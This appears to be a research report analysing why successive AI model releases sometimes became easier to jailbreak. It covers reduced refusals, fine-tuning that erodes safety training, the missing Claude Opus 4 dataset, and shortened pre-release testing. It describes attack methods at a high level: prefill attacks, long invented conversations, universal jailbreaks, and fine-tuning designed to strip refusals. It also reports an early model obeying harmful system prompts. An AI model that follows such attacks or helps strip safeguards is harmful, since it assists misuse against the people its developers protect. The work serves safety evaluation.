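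Stronger protection can also increase false alarms. Anthropic described extra blocks on harmless coding requests as a downside of the classifier it added to Fable 5 in July. Retraining later reduced these blocks. A developer may therefore face a trade-off between protection and false alarms when it first changes a filter, then reduce that trade-off once it has better training data.

### How much fewer refusals could explain

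The Appen results allow a rough estimate of the effect of fewer refusals for two pairs of models. Complete refusals fell from 63% of ratings for GPT-4o to 0.4% for GPT-5. Assuming none of the refusals were harmful, about 52% of GPT-4o's remaining ratings indicated at least mild harm, compared with 27% of GPT-5's. GPT-5's answers were therefore harmful less often when it engaged, so the fall in refusals more than accounts for its higher ASR. However, the two shares cover different prompts, because GPT-5 answered many that GPT-4o refused.

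Most of Claude's regression, by contrast, must have come from what the newer model wrote when it did not refuse. Refusals fell from 13% of ratings for Sonnet 3.5 to about 1% for Sonnet 4.5, while the harmful share of the non-refusal ratings rose from 12% to 19%. The harmful share of all ratings rose by 8.4 points, and fewer refusals account for only 1.5 to 2.3 of those points, depending on which change is calculated first.

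Claude Opus 4.6 is another possible case, since it had a very low over-refusal rate and a higher attack success rate than Opus 4.5 in 0DIN's tests. But 0DIN's figures do not separate changes in refusals from other changes between the two models.

Experiments on smaller models show that refusal training affects resistance to jailbreaks. When Liu and colleagues gave a small Qwen 2 model extra safety training, it rejected far more attacks. Weakening such training could therefore plausibly make a model easier to jailbreak. But their experiment added safety examples to a poorly protected model, which is different from teaching a well-protected one to stop refusing harmless requests.

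Fewer refusals are therefore a plausible partial cause of several regressions. The evidence is strongest for GPT-5's increase in mild harm and Fable 5.1's increase under tree search. A direct test would train two copies of one model that differ only in how strongly the training penalises over-refusal. The tester would then run fresh attacks on both copies and measure over-refusal with difficult acceptable prompts. Developers have the models and data to do this, but no system card for the releases discussed here reports this comparison.

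## Other training changes as a cause

Developers usually change many things about a model between releases, not just how readily it refuses. Training meant to improve something else, such as instruction-following or image input, can weaken refusals. Experiments have produced this effect in several open and commercial models, even when the new training data was harmless. The cause of a regression in a released model is usually unknown, but Anthropic partly explained one in an early version of Claude Opus 4.

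### Two ways safety training can fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for jailbreaks, which match the two reasons NIST gives. One is "competing objectives". Developers train a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, among other goals, and a prompt can put these goals in conflict.

Suppose a developer trains a recipe chatbot to warn about allergens and to follow any format the user requests. A user asks for a peanut sauce recipe in exactly 30 words with no notes, so the chatbot can't fully meet both goals. If the developer later rewards exact formatting more heavily, the chatbot will probably leave out the warning more often, even though the developer didn't change its training on allergens.

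The other explanation is "mismatched generalisation", in which a model has abilities that its safety training did not cover. Suppose a developer uses only English examples to train a library chatbot not to reveal the endings of novels. If the chatbot also learned Welsh from its original training text, it may reveal an ending when asked in Welsh. A successor that can use ten more languages could reveal endings in all of them, even if it follows the rule in English just as well.

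Either process could cause a regression even if no one decided to relax safety. Chu and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 to encoded requests, which GPT-4 was better at reading. Mismatched generalisation would explain this result.

Wei and colleagues tested their ideas by using them to design new attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 in a set based on the developers' red-teaming. When the researchers changed one attack's instructions so that they no longer conflicted with refusing, GPT-4 stopped giving harmful answers. This is good evidence that competing objectives can cause a jailbreak, but it doesn't establish why one model is easier to jailbreak than another.

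Later researchers still treat the question as open. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls Wei and colleagues' account a prominent hypothesis but says the reasons for these failures are not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) finds that attacks can succeed by combining techniques a model resists individually, and claims this as new support for mismatched generalisation. But combining techniques may also increase the conflict between the model's competing goals, so the success of these attacks does not clearly favour either explanation.

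Wei and colleagues also argue that making models larger will not solve the problem, because a larger model still has conflicting goals and its new abilities may add to what safety training has to cover. GPT-6 Astra's strong results are consistent with this, since OpenAI attributes part of the improvement to new training techniques.

### Further training on harmless data

Further fine-tuning can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, even when the training data is harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 chat model on widely used sets of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 plain harmful requests before and after the training, and GPT-4 scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5.

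| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (text) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (text) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have lost part of what they learned in safety training as their weights changed, or that training only on helpful answers may have shifted the balance between helpfulness and caution.

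Adding safety examples to the Alpaca data helped only partly. With 250 to 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate after training was between 19.7% and 22.1%, still about four times its original rate. Using 1,000 worked no better than 250. Qi and colleagues had expected only a partial fix, because OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to make the original model safe.

These experiments resemble the further training a customer might do on a finished model. But a developer building a successor can repeat its full safety training after adding a new skill. The results suggest that developers should do this, because later training may undo refusals the model learned earlier.

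### More recent experiments

*Attack via Overfitting* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) tests a deliberate attack that fine-tunes models on a small set of harmless examples designed to remove their refusals. After the attack, the ten models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 8B, gave harmful answers to 95% of harmful requests on average. In the Appen study, Ford and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that safety may not improve steadily across training updates. The paper shows how fragile refusals can be, but it did not compare developers' successive releases and provides no evidence that any developer's own updates weakened refusals.

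As a control, Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned all ten models on Alpaca without trying to weaken their refusals. Afterwards, each model gave harmful answers to between 36% and 42% of the requests. Newer models did about as badly as older ones. The rate was 37.3% for Llama 3 8B compared with 35.6% for Llama 2 7B, and 38.1% for GPT-4.1 compared with 41.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The results table omits the models before fine-tuning, so the size of each increase is unclear. Llama 2 probably gave few harmful answers at the start, since it gave them only 4.4% of the time after training on ten ordinary examples. Its rate of harmful answers after Alpaca training is more than twice the rate Qi and colleagues reported, partly because Xie and colleagues also counted answers with the second-highest harm score as harmful.

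In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that the harmless datasets used in earlier studies did comparatively modest damage to small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They note that a moderation filter flagged examples in some of those datasets, so the data may not have been entirely harmless.

Wang and colleagues did far more damage by training models to answer harmless prompts that the models had previously refused. In one comparison, they trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on two sets of prompts with the same harmless answers. The model had initially refused more than 90% of the prompts in each set. It failed to refuse 5% of 520 harmful requests after training on one set and 69% after training on the other. They conclude that the damage was small when the model could learn a narrow exception and large when it had to change its refusals more generally.

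Each figure comes from a single training run, and the test checked only for stock refusal phrases, so some of the answers may have been harmless. Those weaknesses alone are still unlikely to explain a gap this large. In the paper's main experiments, which used another training set of this kind, a judge model also rated more answers as harmful for all three trained models.

The experiment is direct evidence that reducing over-refusal can weaken refusals of harmful requests. Developers also train models to answer harmless prompts that earlier versions refused. But Wang and colleagues wrote their prompts to provoke refusals, and a developer can add to the training data harmful requests that the model should still refuse. The experiment also tested plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks, so the effect on jailbreaks could be larger or smaller.

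*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier studies for the claim that training on just 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety. One of those studies, by He, Xia and Henderson, selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones, according to Wang and colleagues. Ordinary examples may therefore do less damage.

Training on selected recordings can have a similar effect on models that accept speech. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that training on harmless audio raised jailbreak success from single digits to as much as 87% in tests of three models. The models could still detect harmful requests afterwards but refused fewer of them. Rodríguez and colleagues had found the same pattern when they gave models tools.

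### More literal instruction-following

Zang attributes the Promptfoo customer's problem to GPT-4.1's training, which taught the model to follow instructions more closely and literally than GPT-4o does. This is an example of competing objectives. A model trained to give more weight to all instructions may also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document.

SplxAI's tests of its financial-advice chatbot fit this explanation. GPT-4.1 did poorly with instructions written for GPT-4o but rejected most attacks after the testers rewrote the instructions. With a more literal model, developers may have to state prohibitions that an older model would have inferred.

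Zang's explanation is plausible but untested. GPT-4.1 may differ from GPT-4o in many other ways, and Zang does not measure how literally either model follows instructions. One test would be to hide harmless instructions in documents, such as a request to reply in capital letters. If GPT-4.1 also followed those more often than GPT-4o, the explanation would be more convincing.

Literal instruction-following could also make a model harder to jailbreak, because the training that makes it obey a user's trick may make it follow the safety rules in a system prompt more strictly. The overall effect would depend on which instructions the developer trained the model to prioritize. Promptfoo's evidence is about prompt injection, so it doesn't show which effect is larger for jailbreaks.

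### Image training

Mitra suggests that Gemma 3 was easier to jailbreak than Gemma 2 because adding image input disrupted the internal patterns that its safety training relied on. He lists other possible causes, including a different mix of training data and a change in how Google trained the model on human preferences. Gemma 3 may also have been more capable, which would let the automated search find stronger attacks.

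Gemma 4 also accepts images and was the hardest of the four generations to jailbreak, so image input does not necessarily make a model less robust. Image training could still have made Gemma 3 easier to jailbreak, because Google may have fixed the problem in Gemma 4.

Qi and colleagues' experiment with LLaVA-Instruct is a more direct test. They connected Llama 2 to a vision encoder and trained it on questions and answers about images. The share of requests that drew the most harmful answers then rose from zero to 18.8% (about 62 of 330). This shows that adding image input to a finished text model can weaken its refusals.

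Further training without safety examples, rather than the images themselves, may explain most of the increase. Training the same model on Alpaca, which contains only text, raised the rate to 16.1%, or about 53 requests. The difference of nine requests between the two kinds of training could easily be due to chance.

The subjects on which the models got worse also suggest general erosion. In Qi and colleagues' tests, harmless fine-tuning consistently did more damage on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other subjects. Gemma 3's rise came mostly from cybercrime and misinformation, and its rate on harassment stayed low. These patterns are similar, but they would also arise if developers had trained their models less thoroughly on those subjects.

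### Reasoning training

Training a model to reason before it answers could weaken or strengthen its refusals. Training mostly on harmless problems, such as those in maths and programming, could erode refusals just as any other harmless data could. But a model that reasons can also recall its safety policy before replying, as OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to do.

Most of the comparisons above favour reasoning models, but they do not isolate the effect of reasoning training. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also differ from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in other ways. The tests of Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on and off measure only the benefit of reasoning while answering. If the training had weakened refusals in both settings, those tests would not show it.

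Xie and colleagues' control group includes Llama 3 8B and a Llama 3 model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning examples. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the two gave harmful answers at similar rates, 37.3% and 35.8%. This suggests that reasoning training did not make the model much more likely to give harmful answers after fine-tuning, but it does not show how the two compared before fine-tuning.

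To isolate the effect of reasoning training, a tester could apply it to one copy of a model and leave another copy unchanged. The tester would then attack both with the same jailbreaks, running the trained copy with reasoning on and off. The results with reasoning off would show whether the training had weakened refusals, and turning it on would show whether reasoning made up for any loss.

### The missing dataset in Claude Opus 4

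Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) reports that early versions of the model would often follow clearly harmful system prompts. In simulations, they helped users buy illegal drugs and stolen identities, and gave advice on terrorist attacks.

In a more targeted test, the system prompt set the model up as part of a deceptive product, such as a medical app that sold sham treatments. Early versions complied almost every time. The released version complied much less often, at about the same rate as earlier Claude models.

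Anthropic discovered that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. This looks like mismatched generalisation, because the model's other safety training did not carry over well to harmful instructions in the system prompt.

Anthropic does not think omitting the dataset was the only cause, and says it had to change its safety training in several ways to fix the behaviour. Fortune (2025), by contrast, reported that restoring the dataset largely solved the problem.

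Anthropic caught this regression before release, but it did not fully remove another one. In a prefill attack, a developer using the API makes it look as though the model has already begun a harmful answer. An early version of Opus 4 was very vulnerable to this, and after targeted fixes, the model was still slightly more vulnerable than its predecessors. Another attack, which uses a long invented conversation, worked on Opus 4 about 25% of the time, almost exactly as often as on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 3.

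### How to find the cause

Outsiders can seldom explain a regression in a closed model because they see only the finished versions. Between releases, a developer may change the training data, architecture, size, safety training and filters all at once. Although Gemma 3 can be downloaded, Mitra would still have needed details of its training to choose between the possible causes.

Anthropic had those details for Opus 4. An early version of the model also sometimes treated a fictional company from one of Anthropic's papers as real. Anthropic traced this to about 150,000 transcripts from the paper's experiments, which had ended up in the pretraining data without the instructions that explained the fiction. Someone outside Anthropic might have guessed this cause but could not have confirmed it.

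A developer can also save copies of a model during training and test each one against jailbreaks to find the stage at which the attack success rate rose. The developer could then return to the last copy before the rise and repeat that stage with one change, such as replacing the image data with the same amount of text. If the rate rose only with the images, they would be the likely cause. Removing the images without replacing them would be less informative, because the model would also get less training.

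The developer would need to repeat each version of the training several times, because results can vary between runs. It would also need to test every resulting model with new attacks and with harmless questions disguised in the same ways. The harmless questions would show whether attacks succeed because the model refuses less or because it understands disguised questions better.

Outsiders can run a smaller version of this experiment by training three copies of an open text model: one on text, one on images, and one on images and safety examples. Comparing the first two would isolate the effect of images, and the third would test whether safety examples prevent any harm to robustness. The results could establish that image training can make a model easier to jailbreak, but only Google could test whether it did so in Gemma 3.

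## Shortened release testing as a cause

Some of OpenAI's testers have complained that the company rushed safety testing to meet launch dates. Short testing can miss a weakness that longer testing would have caught in time to fix, though it does not create the weakness. There is good evidence that OpenAI tested some models in 2024 and 2025 for much less time than it tested GPT-4. There is little evidence that this caused any known jailbreak regression, and in several cases OpenAI knew about the regression when it released the model.

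### What more testing time could catch

The value of extra testing time depends on how hard a weakness is to find. Suppose five testers each work 40 hours a week, and every hour of work has the same small chance of exposing a particular weakness. If finding it takes *m* hours of work on average, the chance of finding it within *t* hours of work is 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*).

| Average effort needed | Chance of finding it in one week (200 hours) | Chance of finding it in six weeks (1,200 hours) |
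|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 hours | 18% | 70% |
| 10,000 hours | 2% | 11% |

In this example, cutting testing from six weeks to one matters most for weaknesses that are moderately hard to find. Testers will find the easy ones in either case and will probably miss the hardest ones.

Many of the reported regressions would be easy to find because they raised the success rate of common attacks. At the rates Franco measured, 200 persuasion attempts on each model would produce about one success against Fable 5 and 15 against Fable 5.1. Mitra's searches, which exposed Gemma 3's weakness, took about four hours each. A developer could run both kinds of test within a week, so lack of time is a poor explanation for missing declines that large.

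Fixing a weakness can take longer than finding it. Anthropic had to change its safety training in several ways to fix the early version of Claude Opus 4. A tight launch date may therefore do more harm by leaving no time for fixes than by causing testers to miss weaknesses.

### Reports that OpenAI cut its testing time

In 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed a set of safety tests for GPT-4o into one week before the model's May launch. According to the article, some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry, and before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

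A representative of the team responsible told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests, but called the timing "squeezed". The team had rehearsed in the weeks before and booked human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said the company would allow more time in future.

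These tests checked for catastrophic risks, such as whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. They mainly measure what a model can do, so even a much longer round might not have shown whether GPT-4o was easier to jailbreak than its predecessor. The Post's sources did not name any weakness that testers missed during the hurried week.

Eleven months after GPT-4o's launch, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time for a new model from months to days. The newspaper's sources were eight staff members and outside testers, who said they had "just days" for the work, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the model as o3.

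Testers had up to six months with GPT-4, and they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A few days of testing could have missed those capabilities. But later testers might have found the same problems sooner, because they could start from what earlier ones had learned.

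OpenAI replied that it had shortened some of its tests by automating them. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks. Automation plausibly explains part of the cut in testing time, since software can send thousands of prompts in a day, but it is a less convincing substitute for experts who invent new attacks.

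Later results for o3 do not suggest that its short testing period led to a regression. In OpenAI's 2025 cross-test with Anthropic, o3 generally resisted jailbreaks better than the older GPT-4o. Better safety training can make a new model more robust even if the company rushes testing, though longer testing might have found weaknesses in o3.

### GPT-4.1's missing safety report

A few days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI repeated this defence when it added the model to ChatGPT. It also launched a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish internal results more often, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*.

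OpenAI may have run the tests without publishing a report, but without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the company had noticed the problems that SplxAI later found in its financial-advice chatbot. Many of those problems involved harmless requests outside the chatbot's purpose, which an ordinary jailbreak test would not have covered no matter how long it ran.

### Testing periods in 2026

OpenAI says that four private red-teaming organisations had access to GPT-5.6 from 3 June 2026 and tested its safeguards for more than a month. It published the system card on 9 July, but had already released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The outside testing therefore began about three weeks before the first release and continued after it.

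OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, each of which works on many different forbidden requests. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. With the safeguards in place, the best jailbreak it found initially succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and on none after further fixes. A company can therefore fit far more testing into a month than it could a few years ago, so the number of days alone is a poor measure of effort.

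Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company's own teams, private organisations and the US and UK governments spent thousands of hours red-teaming the model in the weeks before launch. In the final month, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards.

| Model | Testing described | Reported length |
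|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Safety testing | Up to six months |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Catastrophic-risk tests | One week |
| o3 (2025) | Evaluations by staff and outside testers | Days |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | Red-teaming of safeguards | Weeks |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Outside red-teaming for jailbreaks | More than a month |

These figures support the claim that OpenAI gave testers much less time in 2024 and 2025 than it had for GPT-4, but not that testing periods have kept shrinking since. They cover different kinds of testing, so they do not establish a trend. The first three also come from press reports, and the last two from the developers.

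Safety tests may also be run on a version that differs from the released one. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that OpenAI defended testing "near final" models in its reply to the Financial Times story. SecureBio tested a "representative launch candidate" of GPT-5.6 Sol. Results from an earlier version can mislead in either direction. The early version of Claude Opus 4 was much easier to misuse than the released one, but a late round of training could also weaken a model that had passed its tests. Running a stored set of jailbreaks on the final version would be a quick way to check for this.

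### Weaknesses that developers knew about

OpenAI disclosed the lower jailbreak scores of GPT-5.2 Instant, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.5 Instant in the models' system cards, so it did not need longer testing to find these declines. More time might have allowed OpenAI to fix them, but it did not say in the cards whether the launch dates prevented that.

Anthropic likewise knew that Fable 5.1 was slightly more susceptible to harmful requests made to look legitimate. The company may still have underestimated the problem, since it did not publish a test like Franco's.

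GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller known decline, in how the model itself handled biology requests without its filters.

| Biology prompts | Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | Safe answers | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Dual-use | Safe answers | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| Harmless | Not over-refused | 91.7% | 98.9% |

Unsafe answers on the severe prompts rose from 4.2% to 5.7%, while over-refusal fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. OpenAI calls this a slight safety regression alongside a meaningful reduction in over-refusal. The card does not give the number of prompts, so the rise in unsafe answers could be chance. The prompts came from red-teaming, ordinary use and synthetic data, so the result does not measure jailbreak resistance alone. If the regression is real, it looks more like a side effect of making the model less cautious than a flaw that testers had no time to find.

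Before launch, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.6 Sol's protections over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long agent tasks such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI knew about this weakness and accepted the risk when it released the model. With extra weeks, it could have made more repairs, but AISI had found a new universal jailbreak after each previous round. Unlike ordinary attackers, AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and could immediately see how the filters classified each attempt.

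*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a July 2026 report by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, suggests that the remaining weaknesses were expensive to find. The testers found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5 below an estimated cost of $14,000, but they broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

AISI's finding is not evidence of a regression. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute had also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute's testers had found vulnerabilities in every system they tested.

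### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

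The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the technique led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The company had warned at launch that some jailbreaks were likely, but its testing had apparently missed this technique.

Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and even Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the problem, and its first statement mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the code. Still, the comparison is relevant, because a bypass gives an attacker little if weaker models offer the same help without one.

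Both 0DIN and the AI4I study found Fable 5 more robust than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, so the suspension does not establish that the newer model was easier to jailbreak. The suspension is also weak evidence of rushed testing, since red-teamers spent thousands of hours and either missed the technique or did not treat it as important. Testers with different methods might have helped more than extra hours from the same testers.

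A delay might have helped if Anthropic had received the report before launch. By 30 June, 18 days after the order, it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

A separate jailbreak claim from the same week remains disputed. A researcher known as Pliny the Liberator said he had bypassed the model's safeguards, but Anthropic replied that his examples did not prove it, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

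### An old jailbreak on DeepSeek V4-Pro

A developer can also miss, or ignore, a weakness that takes only minutes to test. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every harmful request that the testers made directly, but a jailbreak posted on social media for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 worked on V4-Pro without any changes, with a 100% success rate.

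The attack took about 15 minutes of effort. Two others took about 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded 99.6% of the time. DeepSeek could have tried the published jailbreak even on a very tight schedule, so a lack of testing time is an unlikely explanation. The company may not have run the test, or it may have known the result and released the model anyway.

This was not necessarily a regression. Struppek and colleagues give no success rate for V3.2, and the jailbreak may have worked just as well on that model. The failure to fix the jailbreak has lasting consequences because V4-Pro's weights are public. DeepSeek can release a safer version but cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded.

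### When a company slows down

OpenAI has also delayed work for safety reasons. In August 2026, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI says it used the time to strengthen its research environments and monitoring, and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

The pause is evidence that OpenAI does not always put speed first. It is weaker evidence about release testing, because the company was responding to the risks of training and testing powerful models internally. A developer could take those risks seriously and still leave too little time to fix a jailbreak regression before launch.

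### What would settle the question

A better test would compare testing time with regressions across many releases. For each release, the developer would need to publish how many days testers had the final version, how much human and automated testing they did, and which known weaknesses remained at launch. Independent testers would then attack each model and its predecessor with the same methods. If models with shorter testing periods had more regressions that the developer had missed, that would support the idea that short testing lets regressions through. The testers would need to count known regressions separately, because the developer may have lacked time to fix them or decided to accept the risk.

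A study comparing regression rates after long and short testing periods would need many releases. Suppose 20% of models with long testing periods regress, compared with 40% of those with short ones. A researcher would need about 80 releases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. No single company has published nearly enough comparisons.

The results could also mislead if companies spend more time testing the models they consider most dangerous. Those models may attract more attackers after launch, which would make longer testing appear to cause more failures. Comparing similar models from the same developer would reduce this problem.

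Testers could estimate how much shorter testing misses by attacking a model for several months and recording when they find each weakness. If nearly all the serious ones appear in the first few days, longer testing would add little. If many appear between the second and sixth weeks, cutting testing from six weeks to one would leave many serious weaknesses unfound before release. The testers would also need to try each successful attack on the previous model to see which weaknesses were new.

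Outsiders get most of their data on pre-release testing from developers. When City AM covered the testing cuts at OpenAI in 2025, it reported that the EU's AI Act would soon require extensive risk assessments and transparency for advanced systems, while the UK and US had no binding regulation. OpenAI and other companies had voluntarily committed to allow limited outside testing.

After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised to give US government partners earlier access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to let them test the safeguards before broad release. These commitments are also voluntary, and they do not include publishing how long the testers had the final model.
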